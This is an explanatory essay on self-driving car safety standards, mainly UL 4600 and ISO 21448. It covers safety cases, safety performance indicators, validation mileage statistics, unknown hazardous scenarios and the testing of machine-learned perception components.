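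The robotaxi company could track the number of late detections per 1,000 road workers its cars meet. A detection counts as late if the car is less than 40 metres from the worker, and a worker the car never detects also counts as a late detection. Suppose the company sets the threshold at 2 per 1,000. In the first month, the cars meet 6,000 workers and detect 9 late, a rate of 1.5. In the second month, resurfacing season begins and it rains a lot. The cars meet 4,000 workers and detect 22 late, a rate of 5.5.

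A car that never detected a worker has no record of one, so the company needs to count these events using a source that does not depend on the detector, such as lidar data or staff who watch a sample of the recordings.

After the breach, the company can no longer treat the claim about road workers as true, even if nobody has been hurt. Ratiu and colleagues trace three kinds of response to clauses of UL 4600, and the company would probably need all of them here. It can limit operations straight away by lowering speeds, keeping the cars away from known road works or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. Its engineers look for the cause and find that 19 of the 22 workers wore yellow rain suits, which were missing even from the new recordings. They retrain the detector and test it again. The claim that the company's recordings resembled the streets was also false, so the company then corrects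 the safety case and may add an SPI for rain.

Ratiu and colleagues say that how quickly all this has to happen depends on the size of the fleet and how much the risk has increased. The developer makes that judgement. The retraining also may not work. Koopman cites a WIRED report from March 2026 on a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses.

SPIs take much longer to show that a claim about serious harm is false. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident per 100 million km. Suppose a fleet has one such incident in 50 million km. A fleet that exactly met the target would average half an incident over that distance, and would have at least one with a probability of 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, so one incident is not enough to reject the claim. Two or more would happen 9% of the time, and three or more only 1.4% of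 the time. A developer that waited for proof that the threshold had been breached might wait until several people had been hurt.

UL 4600 requires developers to use both lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, and leading indicators, such as late detections, which reveal a problem before it leads to a crash. Developers must also collect SPI breaches, use them to improve the vehicle, and consider whether a software update makes an SPI out of date.

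SPIs matter so much in UL 4600 because of a circular problem that Koopman and Wagner (2020) describe in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. A developer can only find out how safe its cars are by putting many of them on the road, but it cannot justify doing so until it knows how safe they are. They propose letting the developer start when the expected risk is acceptable, even if that estimate is very uncertain, provided it monitors the cars closely and fixes the problems it finds. They rule out launching cars that the developer suspects are unsafe, and they say the approach needs a strong safety culture. Even so, some of the evidence that used to come before a launch now comes after it, and collecting it puts road users at risk without their agreement.

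### Who checks the safety case

Under UL 4600, the development team first checks its own safety case in a self-assessment. An independent assessor, who may work in another part of the same company, then examines it.

In 2019, the drafters said their approach had to include an external assessment, partly for transparency. The published standard does not require one, but Koopman has encouraged companies to hire an outside firm.

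The assessor's job in the first edition was also fairly narrow. According to Safe Autonomy, it was mainly to audit whether the safety case was complete and traceable, so that a reader could follow each claim to its evidence. The development team was responsible for the technical assessment. In the example, an assessor could have confirmed that the claim about detecting people was linked to a test report containing the 99.2% figure, without checking how many of the people wore yellow.

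The second edition fixed this, at least in its written requirements. The independent assessor must now examine the technical substance of the safety case as well as its form, as Koopman explained in *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2* (2022). This improvement makes the choice of assessor more important, because judging a detector takes much more expertise than checking cross-references.

Koopman told Mobility Engineering that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". The assessor's report states how far the developer has met the requirements but does not disclose the safety case, and the developer does not have to publish the report. UL 4600 does not give a successful company a certificate.

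### What the panel left open

UL 4600 has no pass/fail line, so a developer can follow every step above without learning whether the car is safe enough. The company itself would choose the threshold of 2 late detections per 1,000 workers. It would have to justify the number, and an assessor could find the justification weak, but the standard gives neither of them a correct number to check it against. UL's scope section also excludes the question of how much risk society should accept.

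UL 4600 excludes prototype testing from its scope to the extent that the safety argument relies on a person to drive or supervise the system. It therefore does not cover how a company can make sure that a safety operator is watching the road. The Tempe crash raised that question because Uber's test car had a safety operator behind the wheel.

UL describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, even for the vehicles the standard covers. In a statement that The Robot Report quoted, UL also said that conformance "is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle".

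These gaps made agreement much easier, because developers with rival sensors, an insurer and a consumer group could approve the same text without agreeing on how many deaths per million kilometres would be tolerable. UL later gave the US National Institute of Standards and Technology much the same reason as Prince had, that its usual prescriptive approach "is not practical" for such products. The panel agreed mostly on a list of topics that any serious safety case has to cover. That is a smaller achievement than agreeing on what makes a car safe, but it was possible in 2020.

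Letting each company set its own risk threshold mainly disadvantages people outside the company. Two robotaxi firms can both conform to UL 4600 even if one accepts ten times as much risk as the other, and a passenger or road worker can't tell the difference from conformance alone. The company that sets the threshold also loses money for every month it postpones its launch.

### Do safety cases make engineers overconfident?

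Safety cases had critics long before UL 4600. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People asked to show that a system is safe will focus on evidence that it is. Leveson preferred asking them to show that it is unsafe, because they would then look for different evidence and might interpret the same test results differently. In the road-worker example, an engineer trying to refute the claim would first examine the 80 people the detector missed, whereas one trying to support it would look no further than the 99.2% figure.

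The best-known example of a failed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that it had become a paperwork exercise, because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service was safe anyway. BAE Systems, which prepared the safety case, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

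UL 4600's pitfalls answer Leveson's criticism fairly directly. They make whoever writes a safety case consider specific ways the argument could be wrong, which is close to the task she preferred. Ordinary prompt elements also help, because someone who had never thought of resurfaced roads now has to. But the lists contain only mistakes the panel knew about, and the person who writes the safety case also writes the answers to them, so an engineer who believes in the detector can deal with a pitfall about averages in two confident sentences.

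The lists do less to address the problem that Haddon-Cave found. BAE's engineers had a long list of hazards and did not finish working through it, so a longer list would not have helped them and might have made things worse. Haddon-Cave recommended succinct safety cases with few documents, but the third edition of UL 4600 runs to 291 pages, and a developer has to address most of its items. Companies may skip what does not apply to their vehicle, but they need a good deal of paperwork to work out what applies and record their reasons for leaving out the rest.

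An independent assessor should catch both problems, and since 2022 the assessor has at least had to look at the substance. But in the Nimrod case, QinetiQ was a separate company and still signed off on work it had not read. Requiring an outside firm would therefore not have been enough to make UL 4600's assessments reliable, although it would have removed the pressure on an employee who has to tell the boss that the launch must wait. More openness might have helped more, because if outsiders could read at least a summary of the safety case, approving a bad one could damage the assessor's reputation.

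SPIs withstand the criticism better than any other part of UL 4600 because they do not depend on anyone's attitude. The 22 late detections would have contradicted the company's claim however much its engineers believed it. But people still choose what to measure and where to set the threshold, and an optimistic engineer may choose badly. Ratiu and colleagues note that a claim can be false without any SPI showing it, since a safety case contains too many claims to monitor them all and each SPI catches only some of the ways its claim can fail.

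They suggest monitoring the SPIs themselves. If a crash happens without a warning from any lower-level SPI, the developer should count that as evidence that its set of SPIs is inadequate. In the example, if a car hit a road worker while the late-detection rate was still 1.5, the crash would show that the company had been measuring the wrong thing. This check is sensible, but the company could learn from it only after a crash.

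The three measures address Leveson's criticism better than Haddon-Cave's. UL 4600 gives a lot of help to an author who wants to find mistakes, but it probably doesn't stop someone who only wants to finish the document, at least until the cars are on the road and the SPIs start producing data.

### Whether acceptable total risk is enough

Koopman himself has since argued that UL 4600's definition of "safe" is too narrow. Under the standard, an item is safe if its total remaining risk is acceptable according to the safety case. One prompt element highly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. This is stricter than checking each hazard separately, because many small risks can add up to a large one, but the total does not show who bears the risk.

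In another invented example, human drivers kill 100 people over a very large distance, two of them road workers. Over the same distance, robotaxis kill half as many people (50) but four times as many road workers (eight). A developer could define this result as safe in its safety case and still conform to UL 4600, as long as it argued the point properly.

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman and Widen argue that the public would be unlikely to accept such a result. They call it risk transfer and consider road workers one of the groups vulnerable to it. They give the hypothetical example of a technology that halves total deaths but whose remaining victims are all children getting on or off school buses. They also object to cars that run red lights or roll through stop signs, even if the overall numbers improve, because 40 years of good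 driving does not give a human driver the right to kill someone negligently.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* proposes a different definition, under which a vehicle would be acceptably safe if it met a set of constraints. One constraint would limit total risk, and others could limit the risk to particular groups or forbid certain violations of traffic law. The road-worker claim would then become a separate condition, and lower risk to passengers could not make up for a failure to meet it.

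UL 4600 lets developers adopt such constraints voluntarily. Koopman and Widen doubt that this is enough, since companies that mainly want to comply have a strong incentive to choose the least expensive reading of a definition. Their doubt is notable because Koopman was the standard's lead technical contributor, and the freedom to define "safe" allowed the panel to agree.

Their proposal to avoid risk transfer may reduce the benefit of the technology, as they partly acknowledge. In the invented example, keeping the robotaxis off the road until they can detect road workers would mean 100 deaths instead of 50 for every such distance driven in the meantime. Koopman and Widen would probably reply that nobody could know those totals in advance, since deaths are too rare for a young fleet to measure. But if a detector misses people in yellow, engineers can find and fix that defect early.

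That is a good reason to fix the detector, but it does not settle which groups should have their own limits or how strict those limits should be. UL 4600's scope section still excludes ethical questions about acceptable risk. To adopt Koopman and Widen's definitions, the panel would at least have to require developers to say whose risk they had considered, and its members might find it harder to agree on that requirement than on the sensors.

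## ISO 21448: how it deals with unsafe scenarios nobody has identified

UL 4600's lists contain only hazards that somebody has already thought of, so the standard relies on safety performance indicators to reveal others once the cars are in service. Under ISO 21448, developers divide the situations a vehicle might meet into those they have identified and those they haven't, and keep trying to shrink the set of unsafe situations they haven't identified.

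### Four areas

In ISO 21448, a scenario is a situation that unfolds over a stretch of time, such as a car approaching a metal bridge in the rain with a truck close behind. The standard divides scenarios into four areas, depending on whether the vehicle handles them safely and whether the developer knows about them.

| Area | Scenarios | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known and safe | Keeps them safe while changing other things |
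| 2 | Known and unsafe | Improves or restricts the system until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 3 | Unknown and unsafe | Searches for them |
| 4 | Unknown and safe | Nothing |

Each area's size represents its share of scenarios. When a test driver finds an unforeseen dangerous scenario, the scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2, and then to Area 1 once engineers have fixed it. The list of known problems may therefore grow for a while even when a project is going well. The 2019 text sets the goal of making Area 3 as small as possible "with an acceptable level of effort", and leaves the developer to decide how much effort is acceptable.

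The full standard, ISO (2022), splits the cause of an unsafe scenario into two parts. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the system's specification or a limit to its performance. A triggering condition is the feature of a scenario that turns this weakness into dangerous behaviour. (The 2019 text called it a triggering event.) Suppose an emergency braking system mistakes a roadside sign for a car ahead. The insufficiency is that the system can't tell signs from cars accurately enough, and the triggering condition is whatever made this particular sign look like a car. Most signs don't cause this mistake, so the weakness can go unnoticed for years.

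Some accidents happen only when several weaknesses combine. In another of ISO's examples, a hands-free highway assistant steers along a wrong path because of a perception error, the driver isn't watching, and the camera that monitors the driver fails to detect the inattention. The perception error and the camera's failure have separate triggers. Engineers who have found both weaknesses may still not know how often the two triggers occur together.

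### The loop

The standard describes steps that a developer repeats until the remaining risk is acceptable. The table follows an example from the 2019 text, an emergency brake that uses radar.

| Step | Clause | The radar brake |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the function | 5 | The radar measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the car brakes if a collision is imminent |
| Find and rate the hazards | 6 | If the car brakes for nothing in heavy traffic, the car behind may hit it |
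| Find the triggering conditions | 7 | Manhole covers, tunnels and drink cans can return an echo like that of an obstacle |
| Modify or restrict the function | 8 | Engineers limit how hard or how long the car may brake |
| Plan the tests | 9 | They define test cases for known and unknown scenarios |
| Verify (Area 2) | 10 | They test the known triggers on a track, in simulation or on the road |
| Validate (Area 3) | 11 | They drive a long distance in conditions typical of the market |
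| Decide on release | 12 | They show that the brake has met its targets |
| Monitor vehicles in service | 13 | The 2019 example ends at release, and ISO added this step in 2022 |

In the example, engineers eliminate every known trigger except a moving drink can, which they accept because they assume that a can rarely rolls in front of a car. That assumption is reasonable but could be wrong, and the process mostly ensures that engineers document it.

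Restricting the function is often the easier repair. If a large object is sticking out of the open trunk, an automatic parking system might hit something with it, so ISO suggests allowing automatic parking only when the trunk is closed. Either kind of repair changes the specification, and the engineers then have to repeat the later steps.

Engineers search for Area 3 scenarios partly by choosing where to drive. ISO recommends driving through Las Vegas at night, for its many lights, passing a snowplough, and overtaking a line of trucks whose shadows cover the next lane. Drivers who know they are testing the sensors may not drive normally, so one suggestion is to tell them they are judging the sound system. Engineers can also learn more from a recorded drive by replaying it with a more sensitive brake, which will react to situations that almost caused a false alarm as well as those that did.

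At the end, the developer accepts, conditionally accepts or rejects the system for release. Acceptance requires sufficient testing in which nobody saw unintended behaviour that could lead to a hazardous event. If testers saw such behaviour, the developer can still accept the system conditionally, provided the developer shows by a specified date that the risk is not unreasonable.

In the 2019 text, only the objectives at the start of each clause are binding. The lists of methods, the formulas and the worked examples are guidance. The objective for Area 3 is fairly demanding, because the developer has to show that the system does not cause an unreasonable level of risk in real use, with evidence that it has met its validation targets.

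This arrangement has probably carried over to the full standard. Each of these clauses still opens with objectives, and a separate subclause identifies the binding parts. Each clause now also ends with a list of work products, the documents that the step should produce, so an assessor has more to check.

### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

A developer needs two numbers to decide when to stop testing. The acceptance criterion is the level of remaining risk the developer judges tolerable, and the validation target is a test result that would show that the system meets the criterion. In ISO's examples, the criterion is one accident per X km, taken from traffic statistics, and the target is an endurance run of Y hours without hazardous behaviour, with X and Y left for the developer to set.

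The criterion can be a principle instead of a number. A company may use the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing the risk until further reductions would cost too much for what they achieve. It may also use the French principle that a new system should be at least as good overall as existing ones. Under the French principle, ISO 21448 allows a company to release a system that makes one hazard worse if it reduces others by enough to compensate. Koopman and Widen object to this kind of risk transfer in UL 4600.

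In a 2020 study for the US road-safety agency, *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount suggested a minimum safety level for each hazard, so that improvements elsewhere could not excuse an unacceptable risk. They wanted a similar minimum added to the British principle, because a company could otherwise release a dangerous system on the grounds that it had found no affordable way to improve it.

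ISO's 2019 guidance does include one safeguard against relying on averages, which is that a scenario can be unacceptable even if the fleet as a whole meets its target. Suppose a metal bridge always triggers the emergency brake. The rate of false alarms across a million cars may be tiny because few of them cross that bridge, but a driver who commutes over it has two false alarms a day.

### From accident statistics to a test distance

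The 2019 text has a worked example of a validation target, again for an emergency brake, and ISO kept it in the 2021 draft of the full standard. The example is a calculation of how far a company has to drive to show that the brake rarely activates for no reason.

The car in the example can brake at up to 0.9 g (8.8 metres per second squared). The system works between 5 and 80 km/h and can reduce the car's speed by at most 50 km/h. A false alarm counts as hazardous if it lasts longer than 340 milliseconds and an attentive driver would see no need to brake. The 340-millisecond limit makes sense because braking force takes time to build up. Deceleration rises by at most 15 metres per second squared each second, so in the first 340 milliseconds the car loses no more than ½ × 15 × 0.34² = 0.87 metres per second, or about 3 km/h.

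Engineers then simulate what happens when the braking lasts longer. Two cars travel at the same speed on a straight road, and the one in front brakes for no reason. The engineers run the simulation many times, each time drawing the gap between the cars and the reaction time of the driver behind at random from known distributions.

A rough calculation shows why both matter. Suppose both cars are travelling at 80 km/h, the front car drops to 30 km/h, and the driver behind brakes at 7 metres per second squared (an invented figure). A driver who reacts after one second needs a gap of about 13 metres to avoid a collision, and one who reacts after one and a half seconds needs about 20 metres.

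The simulation gives P(v), the share of false alarms at speed v that end in a collision. It is the sum of the shares for each possible difference in speed at impact, δv:

P(v) = Σ P(v, δv)

Accident statistics supply the other half of the calculation. ISO takes the number of cars in a country (N), the average distance each one covers in a year (K), and the yearly number of rear-end collisions on roads with a given speed limit (A). With a safety factor C that lengthens the result, the distance between collisions is

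T(v) = C × N × K / A(v)

and the distance the company has to cover for that speed limit is

D(v) = P(v) × T(v)

The last step multiplies by P because most false alarms do no harm. If one in ten causes a collision, the brake can have ten false alarms for every collision allowed.

ISO's calculation gives a separate mileage for each speed limit, which depends on the country's statistics. In an invented example, 30 million cars each drive 12,000 km a year, or 360 billion km in total, and there are 40,000 rear-end collisions a year at the speed limit in question. With C set to 1, T is 9 million km. If 10% of false alarms end in a collision, D is 900,000 km.

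The company also has to drive in a representative mix of conditions. ISO's sample plan has 50% of the driving by day, 35% at night and 15% at dusk, with 65% in clear weather and smaller shares for rain, fog and snow. (The weather shares add up to only 97%.)

The calculation allows more risk than its premise suggests. ISO assumes that the public accepts the present rate of rear-end collisions and wants a car with the brake to be no riskier than one without it. But with C set to 1, a brake that only just met the target would add as many rear-end collisions as already happen. Either the safety factor or the collisions that the brake prevents would have to make up for the added ones.

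Still, this is a clever way to deal with Area 3. The test counts false alarms whatever their cause, so nobody has to think of the painted child or the drink can beforehand. But the example leaves out the opposite mistake, where the brake fails to react to a real pedestrian. That omission is easier to defend in a car with a driver, who is supposed to brake anyway, than in a driverless car, where missing a pedestrian would be the main worry.

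### How long a clean record has to be

ISO gives the general rule behind such distances in another annex. It rests on the same reasoning as the University of York's figure of 11.6 million km without a collision. To claim with 95% confidence that dangerous events happen less often than r times per mile, a developer has to drive n miles without one, where e^(−rn) = 0.05. That gives

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

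In the braking example, driving 900,000 km without a false alarm would give only 63% confidence that false alarms occur no more than once per 900,000 km, because 1 − e^(−1) = 0.63. ISO considers that the simulation may be conservative enough to make up for the low confidence. A company that wanted 95% confidence would have to drive 2.7 million km without a false alarm, which 100 test cars could do in a year at 27,000 km each.

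The American death rate in the early 2010s was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A developer would need to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars' death rate is no higher. Waymo's fleet has driven that many miles without a human driver, but with many versions of its software.

The test also often fails cars that are safer than the benchmark. A car twice as safe would get through 275 million miles without a death only 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time. After one death, the total distance needed for 95% confidence rises to about 4.74 / r, or 435 million miles. If the death happens early, the developer has further to go than if it had started again from zero, as ISO warns in its annex.

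ISO suggests several ways to reduce the amount of test driving. A company can replace some road miles with simulated ones, use what it learned from earlier models, or account for how often a hazard can lead to harm. Unnecessary braking, for example, causes a rear-end collision only if another car is following. These methods are sensible for an automatic brake, but simulation helps less with Area 3 than with Area 2 because a simulated street contains only what somebody decided to put in it.

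### Rare hazards and new software

The number of causes of danger doesn't change the result of the rule of three over r, but it greatly affects how much a developer gains by fixing the causes it finds.

Two cars might each meet an unsafe scenario once per million miles on average. In the first car, the cause is always the same, such as metal bridges. In the second, there are 1,000 different causes, each of which turns up once per billion miles. If both companies test for 10 million miles, each sees about ten dangerous events. The first company fixes its bridge problem and has a safe car. The second fixes ten separate problems, which reduces its risk by 1% because 990 remain.

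At that pace, the second company would have to drive about 700 million miles to find half of its problems. Even if its engineers did excellent work, the car would hardly improve from one year to the next. Engineers often call such a collection of rare, varied hazards a long tail. Nobody knows beforehand which of the two cars a real one will resemble more, but city streets have many rare hazards, which suggests the second.

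Software updates make the required mileage harder to reach. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that drives 50 million miles a year would take five and a half years to drive 275 million miles. If the company changed its software every month and counted only the miles since the last change, it would never count more than about 4.2 million miles. Driving that far without a death shows, with 95% confidence, only that the death rate is below 72 per 100 million miles, 66 times the benchmark.

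Discarding all the miles driven before an update is too strict, since the new version is usually much like the previous one, but keeping them all assumes that the update did no harm. Becker and colleagues point out that a fix can introduce new unknown unsafe scenarios, so a developer may have to restart the test. ISO advises developers to retest every known dangerous trigger at each release, and allows less testing of the rest if they have a proper rationale. This helps prevent old problems from returning but does less to find new ones.

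### A government study of a highway chauffeur

One alternative to driving further is to do more analysis beforehand. Becker and colleagues applied the 2019 text to a Level 3 highway chauffeur, a system that drives on a highway and lets the person behind the wheel look away until it alerts them. They studied how it keeps to its lane and changes lanes by analysis alone, without simulation or road tests.

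The analysis identified four vehicle-level hazards, such as leaving the lane or moving into an occupied one. It found 81 triggering events, 59 from system limits and 22 from foreseeable misuse, and proposed 126 measures against them.

The search also drew on the categories that American officials use to record fatal crashes. Some of these describe erratic drivers, which suggested a problem with the common technique of following the vehicle ahead when lane markings disappear. This is dangerous if that vehicle is swerving, so the proposed remedy is for the car to check its own path against landmarks. Crosswinds and black ice, which a camera can't see, led to the idea that the car should compare its planned path with the path it actually took.

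Crash records contain scenarios that an engineer might not think of. But they come from human driving, so they won't include mistakes that only a machine would make, such as braking for a picture of a child. The list of scenarios also becomes unmanageable when conditions are combined. Becker and colleagues collected 210 variables, which form more than 1.5 million possible sets of three. Many of those sets are impossible or harmless, but someone has to identify them.

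They also proposed a formula for a system that can hand control back to a person:

F ≥ P₁ × [P₂ × P₃ + (1 − P₂) × P₄]

Here F is the highest tolerable crash rate, and P₁ is the rate at which the car meets a trigger that requires a person to take over. P₂ is the probability that the system doesn't detect its own mistake. P₃ is the probability that the person fails to prevent a crash when there is no alert, and P₄ is the same probability when there is one.

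F could be the rate of lane-change crashes on American highways, which they give as 43 per billion miles. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the car meets a trigger once per 100,000 miles and misses 1% of its own mistakes, and that the person fails half the time without an alert and 0.2% of the time with one. The result is 70 crashes per billion miles, which is too many. If the car missed only 0.4% of its mistakes, the rate would be 40, just below F.

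The formula shows where an improvement would help most, but Becker and colleagues acknowledge that data for all four probabilities is not readily available. Area 3 makes this worse, because the system is probably also bad at recognising a trigger that the engineers never thought of. P₂ is therefore likely to be higher for unknown scenarios than for the known ones on which a company can measure it. To confirm the final rate of 43 per billion miles directly, the company would still need about 70 million miles without a lane-change crash.

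The experts interviewed agreed that no developer was likely to eliminate Area 3, the unsafe scenarios nobody has identified. How much testing Area 3 requires was still unresolved in 2020, and most of the experts considered this a gap in the 2019 text.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statistical methods can give some information about scenarios that have not turned up yet. The best-known is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Biologists use it to estimate how many animals belong to species they have not yet caught. If most species in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more to find.

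For driving, the estimated rate of new kinds of unsafe scenario is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the distance driven. The company with 1,000 rare problems saw ten different ones in 10 million miles, so its estimate is one new kind per million miles. The true figure is 0.99. The company with the bridge problem saw the same kind ten times and no kind exactly once, so its estimate is zero, but the rule of three over r still allows for up to three new events in 10 million miles.

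This measures Area 3 without waiting for deaths. It depends on people noticing that something dangerous happened. They must also decide which events are of the same kind, which is hard. If a car brakes late once for a dog and once for a fox, an engineer who counts these as two kinds of event will get a higher estimate than one who counts both as "small animals". The estimate also covers only the roads and weather in the sample, and it doesn't indicate how serious the unseen scenarios are.

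A different approach is to search existing data for triggers experts have overlooked. In *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, a doctoral thesis written with the car supplier Bosch, Adee (2023) tried this on a lidar system that detects vehicles. Experts first listed factors that might make the system miss a vehicle, such as rain, reflections or another object in the way. Adee connected these in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link, and estimated the probabilities from recorded drives. Statistical tests then picked out scenes the network explained poorly, and people examined those for a cause. As a result, Adee added traffic density to the network as a new triggering condition.

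Experts can miss something as ordinary as heavy traffic, which is a good argument for checking their lists against data. But the method can only find triggers that are already in the recordings. Adee distinguishes chance and incomplete knowledge from complete ignorance, where the model lacks the relevant factor. Adee concludes that developers can never rule out complete ignorance on open roads.

### Reusing old miles

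Bayesian statistics offers a compromise between keeping all the old evidence and discarding it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven in a city through the winter and must now drive there in summer with the same software.

For each season, an assessor starts out 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of driving in summer and 14% in winter. Many probability distributions fit these beliefs. The method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the car, so the result is cautious as long as the beliefs are sound.

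An assessor wants to support the claim that a car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident in the claim from these alone. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that confidence to about 89.9%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that about 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would raise it as much. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the car is as safe in summer as in winter.

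An exchange rate of about eight to one is more sensible than either extreme. But most of the final confidence comes from the initial beliefs, which already supplied 80%. Without them, the 3/r rule would require 3,000 summer scenarios without a failure for 95% confidence. The belief about summer could also be wrong, because summer has less rain and darkness but may have more children and cyclists on the streets.

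The method does not yet cover software updates, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave to future work. After an update, an assessor would have to say how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one, and they would have nothing like a weather record to base that on.

### Measurement or argument?

ISO 21448 can be read as a standard for measuring the risk from scenarios nobody has identified. Its objectives require a validation target and evidence that the system has met it. A long drive on ordinary roads exposes the system to triggers that nobody has listed. If the emergency brake keeps activating for no reason, engineers will find out, even if they had good arguments that it was safe. A few million kilometres of driving test the emergency brake fairly well.

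One can also read the standard as requiring the developer to make an argument. The developer chooses the acceptance criterion, the target and the length of the test, and may replace road miles with simulated ones if it can justify doing so. None of the formulas in the 2019 text is binding. The 2021 draft has about 19 pages of examples of how to structure the argument, six on the braking example and eight on ways to reduce validation testing.

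Both readings are right, but for different systems. Where the dangerous event is fairly common, as with false alarms in a driver-assistance system, a company can estimate the combined harm from unknown causes without identifying them. For deaths caused by a driverless car, almost no company can drive far enough with one version of its software to measure the rate, so companies have to rely mostly on argument. ISO wrote the braking example for the easier case and kept it in the draft that extended the standard to Level 5.

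Requiring developers to write down a target and defend it is still useful, because the monitoring that ISO added in 2022 can show that the target was wrong. If the engineers expected one false alarm per 900,000 km and drivers report one per 200,000 km, anyone with both figures can see that the argument has failed. But the objectives of the 2019 text don't require a company to publish either figure, so outsiders usually can't make the comparison.

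## What the standards ask of machine-learned components

UL 4600 and ISO 21448 apply to a self-driving car's parts as well as to the whole car. Of those parts, learned components such as pedestrian detectors fit traditional safety engineering least well.

### Training data in place of a specification

ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can specify what a part should do and test it against that specification. They can't do this for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can fully describe how people look to a camera. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* points out that the closest thing a perception system has to a specification is its training set, so engineers cannot fully verify the system and any test of it is incomplete.

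A training set is a poor substitute for a specification. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) noted that training data is difficult to validate and that engineers get no insight into a design from the trained network. Dietterich (2025), a machine-learning researcher, adds that developers usually combine data from as many sources as possible, often collected by other people for other purposes. Nothing guarantees that such data covers the operational design domain (ODD) well. Learning theory provides statistical guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If the cars spend much of their time in conditions that the data covers poorly, the error can be arbitrarily large.

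Retraining a neural network can change all its weights, the numbers that determine its output. A detector that has just learned to recognise people wearing yellow may have become worse at recognising cyclists, so engineers have to repeat tests that the old version passed. When programmers fix a bug in ordinary software, they can usually see which lines changed and retest whatever depends on them.

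Some older standards also do not account for the errors that always remain in a trained detector. Under the European railway standards, engineers calculate failure rates on the assumption that careful development has removed design errors, so the rates cover mainly random hardware failures. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, used UL 4600 for a driverless freight train because that standard lets engineers include the errors left after training in the calculation.

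### What counts as a miss

Chapter 8 of UL 4600 covers the functions that replace the driver, following the usual sequence of sensing, perception, planning, prediction, control and actuation. A developer identifies the hazards that come from having no driver, works out what they mean for the operational design domain (ODD), and then shows how each stage contributes to the hazards and how the design reduces the risk.

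Clauses 8.3 to 8.5 of UL 4600 deal with sensing, perception and machine learning. Clause 8.4.1 requires two error rates, one for missed objects (false negatives) and one for objects that aren't there (false positives). A developer may add "other relevant metrics" and choose the test procedure.

Even a false-negative rate depends on how testers define a miss, which the rate alone doesn't show. Hoss (2023) wrote that there appeared to be no comprehensive published way to define one, and proposed a checklist in *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects*. It includes how annotators label the test data, how to treat hidden objects, which area around the car matters for safety, and how closely a detection must match the real object.

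Suppose a test recording contains 1,000 pedestrians, 20 of them almost entirely hidden behind parked cars. The detector misses those 20 and 10 others. It also places 25 people more than a metre from where they really are. (These numbers are invented.)

| Definition of a miss | Misses | Pedestrians counted | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detection | 30 | 1,000 | 3.0% |
| No detection, leaving out hidden people | 10 | 980 | 1.0% |
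| No detection or more than a metre off, leaving out hidden people | 35 | 980 | 3.6% |

A company could defend any of the three definitions, though the last two would need a separate argument about children who run out from behind parked cars. An assessor who sees only "1.0%" can't tell whether it reflects a good detector or a lenient definition.

The labels can also be wrong. If the annotators overlook the same half-hidden pedestrian as the detector, the miss is left out of the calculation. The scope section of UL 4600's third edition includes the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, in both testing and training, so the safety case has to address the annotators' mistakes as well as the detector's.

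In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) consider it infeasible to measure the false-negative rate over every situation a car might meet. Both work for Edge Case Research, which co-wrote the draft of UL 4600. They suggest using a limited set of test data that covers the critical inputs, much as software testers look for known kinds of defect. This should find more problems per hour of testing. But a test set that deliberately includes difficult cases doesn't give the error rate on ordinary streets, so a company would also need a representative set.

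### Applying UL 4600 to a freight train

UL expected later product standards to adapt UL 4600 to particular uses. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Peleska, Brüning and colleagues tested how far the standard could be adapted, using a thought experiment about driverless trains on open track, where there may be people, fallen trees or cars on the rails.

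They allowed machine learning in safety-critical functions only for perception. Conventional software decides when to brake, and engineers can certify it under the existing railway standards. UL 4600 then has to cover only the parts that recognise things, such as the obstacle detector.

For these parts, they listed what the developer would have to show under chapter 8:

- The developer has defined everything the detector must distinguish, such as an obstacle on the train's own track and one on the next track.
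- The training, validation and test data are diverse enough.
- The network gives the right answer for the right reason, so that the part of the image that leads it to report a car really shows a car.
- Small changes to an image do not change the answer.

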